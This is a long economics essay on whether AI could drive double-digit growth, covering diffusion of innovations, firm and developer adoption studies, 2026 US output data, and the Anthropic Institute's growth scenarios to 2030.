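Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are already exploding. They doubt that this will bring double-digit growth to advanced economies within ten to fifteen years, and Moll has bet money against growth of 15% in the United States. They argue that such growth would need all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
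2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value created.
5. AI automates research, so that technology advances explosively.

Someone who expects fast growth could defend the last of these by pointing to how much AI research AI already does, but could also do without it. In the Y = A·K economy described earlier, output grows by 14% a year with no new technology if people save 57% of output. Explosive technological progress would make double-digit growth easier, but it isn't necessary if machines can replace workers quickly enough.

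*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford on an old worry, that an economy built on mass production must decline once machines take most jobs, because workers are also the customers. But when wages fall, the money from selling output goes to the owners of machines, who can spend or invest it, and governments can tax it and pay it out to everyone else. So the assumption that output will find buyers is defensible over the long run. It is weaker over a few years, since owners might hold back from building factories if they couldn't see who would buy the products.

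Cyberattacks would have to be extraordinarily destructive to cancel out double-digit growth. If they destroyed a steady 5% of output, output would be lower but would grow at the same rate once the share lost stopped rising. Destroying capital is worse, because in the A·K economy, losing an extra 5% of all machines every year would cut annual growth by five percentage points. Jones points out that weak links make such destructive attacks more likely, because an attacker can do great harm by damaging only one essential part of a system, such as the financial network.

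Fast automation across the whole economy is much harder to defend as a ten-year forecast. It would require capable robots as well as software, and firms would have to adopt both quickly. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry judge the whole economy by what they see around them. AI has taken over much of the work of programmers in a few years, but not much of the work of electricians.

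The assumption about spending can fail even if AI works perfectly. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can produce, and AI makes those things 100 times as plentiful. If σ is ½, the share of spending on those things falls from 50% to 1%. Doubling their quantity again would raise total output by only half a percent. The economy as a whole might therefore hardly grow, even if AI output were growing faster than ever.

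### Human services and physical inputs

Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas called this the relational sector, meaning goods and services that are worth more because a person was involved. Even a robot that sings or teaches perfectly can't provide that extra value, because it isn't a person.

Bayesian Investor replies that industry can expand without this kind of work. This is right about steel, chips and power plants, which could multiply even if every concert had a human singer. But GDP could grow much more slowly than physical output, as in Binder's robot economy.

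Relational work would have to be a large part of spending to prevent explosive growth altogether. Suppose it makes up 20% of costs, σ is 0.3, and everything else becomes free. If all the displaced workers moved into relational jobs, total output could rise about tenfold, enough for nearly nine years of growth at 30%. If none of them moved, output would only double. Nobody knows how large this sector would be in a much richer world, or how many people could find work in it.

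Land and minerals are a different constraint because workers moving from other jobs can't replace them. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more of either. If natural resources accounted for 5% of costs and their supply stayed fixed, making everything else free would raise output 20-fold with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of ½, and 3.6-fold with a σ of 0.3. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach those limits in about eleven and five years, respectively. The limits are much higher in Trammell and Korinek's example, where capital could grow 300-fold before its growth rate halved, because the example assumes a σ of 1 between resources and everything else.

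Energy should limit growth less than land does, since machines can build solar panels and power lines. Bayesian Investor still expects energy to be among the main constraints on output after 2030, once robots can do most human work. People usually find substitutes for scarce resources if they have enough time, but they would have very little in an economy that doubled every two or three years.

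## How fast innovations spread, and whether AI speeds them up

A discovery adds nothing to output until people use it. Hanson suspected that industry grew faster than farming because specialists had found a better way to spread knowledge. He also argued that most improvements come from people who build and use things, not from laboratories. If he is right about both, AI that automates research will start a new growth mode only if it also helps people put discoveries to use faster.

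### Journals before factories

A new growth mode should show up first in a small part of the economy, so Hanson looked for things that had been growing at the industrial rate well before output did. His two fits put that rate at one doubling every 6 to 15 years.

Science was the best candidate. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. At that pace, the number of journals grew a thousandfold by 1900, while output in Hanson's series grew about eightfold. Hanson proposed that innovations spread in the farming era as seeds and tools that passed from place to place, and in the industrial era through networks of specialists who wrote down what they knew for others in their field.

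Hanson thought the coincidence supported this idea "only weakly", which seems right. He could choose among several measures that grew at different speeds. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. Anything that starts from almost nothing can also grow quickly for a long time. The 15-year figure matches the four-term sum, but the blended fit he preferred needs something that doubled every six years. None of his measures grew that fast, though he suggested that a broader measure of scientific activity might.

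Better evidence comes from Japan. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) tested the economic historian Joel Mokyr's theory that industry depended on people being able to read about technology easily. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

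The Japanese language had no words for much of the new machinery. The government produced a large technical dictionary and paid for translations, and by 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French. Japan had opened to free trade in 1858 and begun its political reforms in 1868, yet in 1883 raw materials and other primary products still made up 80% of its exports. Over the next 13 years, the share of manufactured goods in its exports tripled.

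Many things changed in Japan in those years, so Juhász and colleagues also compared industries. They measured how closely the wording of each industry's technical manuals resembled that of British patents. The resemblance was strong for textiles and weak for charcoal, which had little to gain from British inventions. Productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster in industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations. It was absent on average in other countries, but appeared more weakly in those where people spoke one of the four main technical languages.

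It is hard to think of another reform that would produce this combination of timing and industries. The result shows that written knowledge helped industry spread. But Japan was catching up with existing technology, so the result doesn't explain why the leading countries had sped up.

The evidence is thinner for the leading countries. *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2005) argues that the Enlightenment brought scientific theory and practical work closer together. *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution* (Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann, 2024) estimates that the shape of the network linking different kinds of invention and British inventors' place in it explain an important share of Britain's lead over France in technological change. This supports the view that connections between inventors' fields mattered, but it doesn't directly test whether knowledge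 had started to travel faster.

### Builders, users and laboratories

Hanson also writes in IEEE Spectrum that most small improvements come from "hands-on builders and users", so things tend to improve more when more people use them. He has long held this view. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records him describing most innovation as "lots of little things", with an occasional bigger one. On the podcast Manifold, he said that an innovation consists of a few elegant ideas and many messy details, and doesn't work until somebody sorts out the details.

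Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses official American figures for 1988–2022 to estimate how much growth comes from research and development (R&D). Output per hour grew by 1.9% a year and TFP by 0.8%. The government's statisticians attribute about 0.2 percentage points a year to R&D paid for by private firms, and Epoch AI adds about the same for public research. R&D would then account for half of TFP growth but only a fifth of growth in output per hour. Additional capital accounts for about half of the growth in output per hour, and the rest comes from things like better management, learning on the job and copying other firms.

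The figure of a fifth probably understates the role of research, because better technology also makes the extra capital worth buying. If we divide the credit for that capital in proportion to TFP, research accounts for about half of growth. That leaves a large share for builders and users, but not most of growth. Nobody measures their contribution directly, and it is part of what remains after economists have counted everything else.

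Some evidence also suggests that separating invention from production helps growth. In a model fitted to the data, Ma (2025), *Specialization in a Knowledge Economy*, finds that better patent protection and cheaper trade explain why American innovation and production have become more separate, and that together they raised annual growth by 0.64 percentage points. A specialist inventor may therefore achieve more than a manufacturer who invents on the side, at least when the inventor can sell the idea to someone who will use it.

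Epoch AI concludes that AI will add to growth mainly by doing ordinary work across the economy. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour, so there is far more to gain from automating work in general. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, accepts that wide use might contribute more to growth but expects companies to automate AI research early, because AI researchers are expensive, few regulations cover their work, and a brilliant idea is useful even if it comes with many bad ones. Both could be right, in which case research would speed up some time before output did.

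Hanson's claim about users doesn't necessarily count against fast growth. If AI did most of the work, AI systems would be the builders and users. They would run into the messy details themselves, and a company could pass on what one copy learned to all the others. The claim is therefore a much stronger objection to a growth explosion confined to the laboratory than to one based on AI workers throughout the economy.

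### How long technologies have taken to arrive

Economists measure two aspects of a technology's spread separately. The *adoption lag* is the time between its invention and its first use in a given country. The *depth of use* is how much of it people there go on to use. A country can get its first telephones early and still have very few of them fifty years later.

Older studies tracked the share of possible users who had adopted a new technology. The economist Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that hybrid maize spread through American farm states along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few farmers were left to adopt it. But the share of adopters doesn't measure how much each one uses the technology, so a firm with one computer counts the same as a firm with a thousand.

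The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn developed a method that captures both lag and depth, which Comin and Martí Mestieri later extended. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied it to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, the equation is

log of use = b₁ + b₂·t + b₃·ln(t − v − D),

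where t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then levels off towards a steady trend. The last term describes that bend. From the shape of the bend, economists can estimate when the technology arrived, even if nobody kept records at the time. The height of the curve, b₁, gives the depth of use once they compare it with the United States.

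| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Depth of use in developing economies (advanced = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
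| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Across all 31 technologies, the average lag is 41 years. The lag has fallen by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, so it is about two-thirds shorter for a technology invented a century later. Depth of use in developing economies averages 53% of the level in advanced economies (another calculation in the paper gives 44%). Among technologies invented before 1990, developing economies got newer ones sooner but fell further behind in depth of use.

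The evidence for these trends is limited. Only 57% of the country and technology pairs gave plausible and precise estimates. The data end in 2023, so the longest lag they could record for 4G was 14 years, and countries that still lacked it were left out. Recent lags therefore look shorter than they will turn out to be. The apparent catch-up in depth after 1990 depends entirely on three generations of mobile networks, for which the data measure how many people live within reach of a signal, not how many use it.

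The measured lag also depends heavily on what counts as the invention. The 37-year lag for electric vehicles starts from a 1973 General Motors prototype that few people would have wanted to buy. AI would seem to have spread very slowly if we counted from its first programs in the 1950s. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?* instead counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and notes that people in almost every country were trying it within days.

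Some of the decline in lags is surely real. In the mid-twentieth century, new electrical goods took more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation in American homes. By the 1980s, they took about half as long. The kind of technology alone explains 58% of the variation in lags, compared with 28% for the country. WIPO attributes the differences between technologies to infrastructure. Mobile phones and language models could use existing networks, while electric cars needed charging stations and stronger power grids.

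World growth has not accelerated since the 1970s, although new technologies have been reaching countries sooner. This is evidence against the view that faster spread is enough to start a new growth mode. Faster spread may only have offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, or a technology's first use in a country may matter much less than how much the country goes on to use it. A shorter lag between countries also raises growth only until the countries behind catch up. Suppose a country is 41 years behind a frontier that advances by 2% a year. Closing the whole gap would multiply its output by about 2.3. If that took twenty years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth, and then the extra growth would end. The countries at the frontier would gain nothing directly.

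### Is AI itself spreading fast?

AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology, measured by first use. The United States accounted for more than 70% of traffic to generative AI services at launch and about 25% a month later, according to WIPO. India, Brazil and several other middle-income countries use these services far more than their incomes would predict. Many poor countries still use them little, partly because internet access is weak and many systems work best in English.

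Use by businesses is much shallower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a special AI section of a US Census Bureau survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. Those firms employed 32% of workers, since large firms are more likely to use AI. Firms' own expectations implied that the share using AI would reach 22% within six months. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was already 50–60%.

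Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, so only about 8% of all firms used it in more than three. Two-thirds of adopters mostly used it to help people with tasks, and 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. In some firms that had not adopted AI for any function, workers still used it on their own for writing or finding information.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared surveys of workers and firms in the United States and Europe from 2025 and 2026. They found large gaps in AI use between the United States and Europe, and between European countries. Differences in workers and types of firm explain an important part of these gaps. Management also matters, since workers use AI more where their employers encourage it. On both sides of the Atlantic, productivity has grown faster in industries that adopted more AI, but Bick and colleagues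 don't claim that AI caused this. Industries that were already improving quickly may have been more ready to try it.

Firms that adopt AI soon use it much more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. The amount of text the product generated for them rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already joined by June 2025, it rose nearly fourfold, so about half the growth came from existing customers. Several of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, and the amount of text is a poor measure of value because longer answers aren't necessarily better. But a nearly fourfold rise in nine months is hard to explain unless firms were finding more uses.

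Knowledge of how to use AI well seems to spread more slowly than AI itself. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) tracks AI specialists as they moved between 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies that hired them became more productive, with gains two to three times as large as those from hiring other information technology workers. Specialists brought little benefit, however, unless they came from firms with few layers of management and a habit of constant experiment. Most of the data predate today's systems, but they suggest that much of the useful knowledge was practical experience that nobody had written down, and so would not have spread through Hanson's journals.

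### Does AI produce more research?

There is now little doubt that AI can make discoveries, since it has solved open problems in mathematics. Its effect on science as a whole is less clear. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports the results of Hao and colleagues (2026), who studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics under study narrowed by 4.63%.

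If AI caused the whole difference and every scientist adopted it, the number of papers would roughly triple, as it would in 24 years if it doubled every 15. This is at best an upper bound, because scientists with large laboratories and plenty of money may be more likely both to use AI and to publish often. The number of papers also becomes a worse measure of knowledge as papers become easier to write. Similarly, a study cited by Demirer and colleagues (discussed below) found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

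The narrowing is small, and it probably occurs because AI does best where there is already a lot of data, so researchers who rely on it tend to work there. But AI can open up neglected topics by supplying the missing data. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, did this for proteins whose structures were unknown. According to Hill and Stein, cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, later basic research on those proteins increased relative to research on proteins with known structures.

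Economic theory also gives reasons to worry about the quality of innovations. In the model from *Bridging Distant Ideas*, AI at first encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields. But as AI takes over more of the research, competitors also innovate faster and new products lose their markets sooner, so under some conditions firms turn to safer, smaller improvements. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models how AI that summarizes existing knowledge for researchers may leave out something that would later have proved valuable. It assumes that only people can have truly new ideas, which looks doubtful as of late 2026. Neither paper tests its mechanism on data, and in both models innovation can still speed up overall.

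### From code to finished software

Software is the one field with good evidence on whether AI speeds up turning an idea into a product people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their data cover three generations of AI tools: autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that write code alongside the person, and agents that finish a task alone.

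The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier. Using the previous year avoids comparing adopters with people who might also be using AI without the study detecting it. The study then measured output at several stages, including commits (saved sets of changes to the code), pull requests (requests for colleagues to review changes and add them to the shared project), and releases (finished versions for people to use).

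| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Gains were smaller for measures closer to something a customer can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. With an elasticity that low, the weak-links formula implies that even free and unlimited AI for tasks that make up half of all costs would raise output by just 26%.

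People may not be using the additional software much either. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of four large app marketplaces and changed little in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them, and more new apps now fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover good ones, but the data aren't enough to determine which.

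The study could miss real gains from AI or exaggerate them. It doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store and may be where AI helps most. A release with ten new features also counts the same as one with a single correction. The researchers checked whether adopters already differed from other developers, but developers may still adopt AI just when they are about to start a busy project, which would exaggerate the gains.

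Earlier data show a similar gap between code and productivity. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, which leads other countries by a shrinking margin. Yet by the end of 2024, AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Beginners used AI the most but hardly benefited. The tools have improved a lot since then, which probably explains much of the difference from the 30% that Demirer and colleagues found, though the two studies measure different things.

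Direct evidence of this kind seems to be missing for medicines, materials and factory equipment. Studies of drug research cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* find that AI speeds up discovery, most of all for moderately novel drugs and in firms with enough expertise to reject false leads. But it takes years to turn a promising molecule into a drug that patients can take, and those studies don't show that AI has shortened that time. A 2023 study on materials found that generative AI could solve some problems but not complicated ones that needed specialist knowledge, though it tested models that are now long out of date. Japan is a good historical case of technology transfer between countries, but there is no comparable study of AI.

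### What AI could speed up

Cheap expert advice is the most obvious way for AI to help. WIPO points out that language models give people access to technical information and also help them interpret it and adapt it to their own situation. Japan needed a government programme to make foreign manuals readable, whereas a small manufacturer today can ask an AI system to translate a manual, explain it and suggest changes to suit its existing machines. The gain may be smaller than Japan's, because much technical knowledge is already online in many languages and the experience that Wang and colleagues studied is harder to put into words.

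AI agents could also adapt innovations themselves. WIPO's example is a digital inventory system for supermarkets, which would need major changes before a corner shop could afford it. Hardly anyone today would pay a programmer to make those changes for a single shop. If an agent could make them for a few dollars, install the system and fix it when it broke, the shop might adopt it years earlier. This seems likely to happen first with software, where AI is strongest. Agents would also be working on the messy details that Hanson thinks make up most innovation.

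Simulated tests could save time before the real ones. AI can rank molecules, materials or designs so that researchers test only the most promising. If better selection raised the share of drugs that succeed in human trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successful drugs. But each drug would still take as long to get through its trials.

### What may stay slow

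Human trials take time because doctors have to wait for a treatment's effects to appear in the body. To learn whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years, they have to wait five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign that it works. Much of the laboratory work before a trial is physical too. Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. Robots might eventually do the other tasks.

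Regulation can slow adoption, but removing it wouldn't always speed adoption up, because inspections and approvals also give people a reason to trust a new product. WIPO notes this effect for cars, aircraft and medicines. An AI system that could produce convincing evidence of safety more cheaply might speed adoption more than weakening the rules would.

Firms also need time to reorganize. Wang and colleagues describe research on the "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt AI often become less efficient at first and gain only after they have retrained staff and changed how they work. American manufacturers that introduced industrial AI followed this pattern. New firms could avoid some of the delay because they have no old habits to change, but they would still have to win customers from established firms.

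Old equipment also slows the spread of innovations, but unlike the other obstacles, it matters less once growth is fast. If machines last 20 years and factories replace them only when they wear out, a better model takes about ten years to make up half of the machines in use. But if the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, more than half of them are less than three years old. Slow replacement could therefore delay the start of explosive growth but do little to stop it later.

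Most other delays hold growth back more as growth speeds up. If each round of innovation has to reach users and raise output before it can pay for the next, the earlier equation for construction delays, g = a·e^(−gτ), also applies to the delay τ between discovery and use. The table solves this equation for a, the rate at which the economy would have to grow without the delay to achieve a given rate g with it.

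| Actual growth | Needed without a 2-year delay | Needed without a 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2.1% a year | 2.7% a year |
| 30% a year | 56% a year | output doubling every 19 days |

A 15-year delay between discovery and use matters little at today's growth rates, but it would rule out growth of 30% a year, since nothing in the earlier models of robots or factories could double the whole economy in 19 days. Growth that depends on a steady supply of new inventions can therefore be explosive only if those inventions come into use within a few years.

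This limit would apply fully to new medicines, new kinds of power plant and anything else people must test for years before they trust it. It would hardly apply to AI that improves its own software, and it wouldn't apply to robots that build more robots of the same design.

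## What output data and forecasts show so far

The United States is the best place to look for an early effect of AI on output because it receives the most AI investment. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If that pace lasted, output would double in about 16 years. Measuring output by incomes instead of spending gives 4.4%, so the strong quarter is probably not an error in one set of data.

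*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. It was then 2.1% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026, before rising to 4.3% in the third. Over the four quarters together, output grew by about 2.2%, a rate at which it would double in 32 years.

Growth in output per hour looks just as ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* puts growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, and its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revises the figure to 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

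### How much of the growth is AI investment

Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, software at 9.6% and research and development at 7.5%, according to the first estimate, reported by Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. These categories include a lot besides AI, but AI is the main reason equipment investment surged.

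Much of that equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add an imported chip to investment and then subtract it as an import. If $6 billion of a $10 billion data centre goes on imported chips and servers, GDP rises by $4 billion. 牛 (2026) reports in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* that net exports took 3.2 percentage points off growth in the third quarter, partly because so many chips and servers come from Asia and Mexico. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres also crowded out home building.

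EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) links to a Business Today estimate that AI investment added 1.39 percentage points to growth over the four quarters to September. That would be more than 60% of growth in the period. If the estimate doesn't subtract imports, the true share is smaller.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment goes from 2% of GDP to 3% in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the year after. A construction boom can therefore lift growth for a few years even if nobody finds much use for the data centres, but the lift ends when spending levels off. Lasting faster growth would have to come from what AI does once companies have installed it.

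### Why one quarter shows so little

Quarterly growth has ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025, typically differing from the average by about 1.8 points. If these deviations are independent from quarter to quarter, it would take more than three years to clearly distinguish a permanent one-point rise from normal variation.

Growth estimates also get revised. In August, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated second-quarter growth at 1.5%, a figure discussed in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* (Batten, 2026), and it later raised the estimate to 2.2%. Its first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. For the fourth quarter, *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9%.

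A jump to 15% growth would be visible at once, but it wouldn't be enough to show that a new growth mode had begun. In the third quarter of 2020, American output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% as businesses reopened after the first months of the pandemic. People didn't take this for a new growth mode, because they knew it was a temporary rebound.

GDP can also miss real gains. If someone pays a few cents for AI advice that a lawyer used to sell for $300, spending falls by almost $300. Statisticians could correct for this by recording a steep fall in the price of legal advice, but only if they treat the AI's advice and the lawyer's as the same service. Completely new goods are harder to account for, because they have no earlier price to compare with. "Real GDP is not a quantity," the economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI.

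This is a good reason not to conclude from ordinary GDP growth that AI is useless, but a weaker reason to think a new growth mode could go unnoticed. If factories and power stations doubled every few months, we would see it in energy and steel use, whatever happened to GDP.

### AI as the small, fast sector

Hanson expected a new growth mode to appear first as a small part of the economy that already grows at the future rate. AI looks like a candidate for that part. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* collects several growth rates. The table converts them into doubling times and includes American railway investment for comparison.

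| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train AI models, since 2010 | fourfold a year | 6 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | threefold a year | 7.6 months |
| Cost of training an AI model, 2016–2024 | 2.4-fold a year | 9.5 months |
| Railway investment as a share of GDP, 1830–1839 | 0.2% to 0.9% | 4 years |
| Railway investment as a share of GDP, 1839–1854 | 0.9% to 2.6%, its peak | 10 years |

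Hanson's four-term sum gives a doubling time of three weeks to four years for the next growth mode. AI's doubling times of six to ten months fall within that range, but they are much longer than the one to two weeks from his blended fit.

This test is easy to pass, though. Computer hardware passed it for decades without starting a new growth mode. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all grew very fast for years and became enormous, while American output per person stayed on its trend of 2% growth a year. The AI companies project faster growth than those three ever achieved, but the railway boom shows how quickly investment can slow once it takes up a noticeable share of GDP.

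The harder part of the test is whether AI keeps growing as fast once it is large, and a simple calculation shows when we would find out. Suppose AI revenue starts at one-thousandth of world output and triples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Counting revenue as output overstates AI's contribution, since AI companies spend much of their revenue on chips and electricity that other industries produce. Even so, total growth would be only 3.2% in the first year and 4.7% in the third, before rising to 8% in the fourth, 16% in the fifth and 37% in the sixth. Today's ordinary growth is therefore compatible with a new growth mode that has already begun, but within a few years either AI's growth would have to slow or the whole economy's would have to speed up.

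Spending on training will reach its limits on a similar schedule. Grok 4, an AI model from July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. If the cost of training a leading model kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by 2034. Nobody could pay that unless AI had by then made the economy much richer, so training costs can't keep growing this fast for long without the faster economic growth they are supposed to be evidence of.

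### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to connect AI's progress to output. It models the American economy up to 2030 and was produced by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Jones also developed the weak-links model with Tonetti.

Their model gets most of its results from one multiplication:

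rise in TFP ≈ s · m · d · a.

Here s is labour's share of income, set at 0.6, and m is the share of the economy's human tasks that AI affects. When one of those tasks comes up, d is how often people or firms use AI for it, and a is the gain in productivity each time they use it, as a natural logarithm. For the middle scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
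|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often they use it (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
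| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time at that rate | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |

(The growth rates are changes in logarithms, so 15.4% is 16.6% in the usual sense. The paper says that incomes per person would double every five years, which is a rounded figure. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) gives four and a half years for the whole economy.)

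The extreme scenario differs from the modest one in every input, and the differences multiply. In the extreme scenario, AI does 7.5 times as many tasks and brings 2.7 times the gain on each, so the rise in TFP is about 20 times as large. More than half of the extra output comes from additional capital, because automated tasks need machines rather than workers. If capital were much harder to add, GDP would be 21% above its path without AI instead of 32%.

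Faster research adds almost nothing to growth in the model. By 2030 it raises the stock of ideas by 0.6% in the extreme scenario, because the model leaves out most of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and his coauthors say their estimate is therefore likely a lower bound. Yet *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's introduction to the scenarios, describes the extreme one as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". The model includes self-improvement only through its assumption about how much AI will be able to do by 2030, and it doesn't test whether that assumption is plausible.

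For mid-2026, the paper sets m at 14%, based on data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and d at 10%, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. Multiplying the two implies that AI is involved in 1.4% of the economy's tasks. With gains of 35–57% each time it is used, AI has so far raised TFP by about a quarter to a third of one percent in total, which is too little to detect in the productivity figures. The share of tasks done with AI would have to double every nine or ten months until 2030 to reach the extreme scenario, every 13 or 14 months to reach the substantial one, and every 28 months to reach the modest one.

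Workers' share of income, another early indicator, falls from 60% to 45% in the extreme scenario. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures it differently, found that it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947. But it had been falling for decades before anyone used language models, so the latest drop could just be a continuation of that trend.

The scenarios end in 2030, so they don't show whether growth of 15% would last. They also assume that AI affects only cognitive work, which makes up about 62% of human tasks. If we extend the formula to the limit, where AI does all of that work infinitely well, and capital is easy to add, output ends up about seven times as large as it would be without AI. Growth could then continue at the 2030 pace for roughly twelve more years before the need for people to do physical work held it back. On these assumptions, the extreme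 scenario is a very large one-time rise in output, and it would become a new era of faster growth only if robots took over the physical work too.

Korinek and his coauthors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Peter McCrory, a coauthor, told Axios, "These scenarios are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

### One formula, two forecasts

Two well-known forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, use nearly the same formula but differ by a factor of ten. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them.

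| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share, adjusted | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Rise in TFP over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10** |

The gap comes from all four inputs combined. Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic about each one, by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which multiply to about 10. Someone who accepted Acemoglu's view of costs and profitability but thought AI could do 60% of tasks would get 2%.

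Dividing each gain by labour's share of 0.6 allows for added capital, and spreading the result over ten years gives an annual growth rate. On top of growth of 2%, Acemoglu's forecast gives 2.1% a year and Aghion and Bunel's gives 3.1%, with doubling times of 33 and 23 years.

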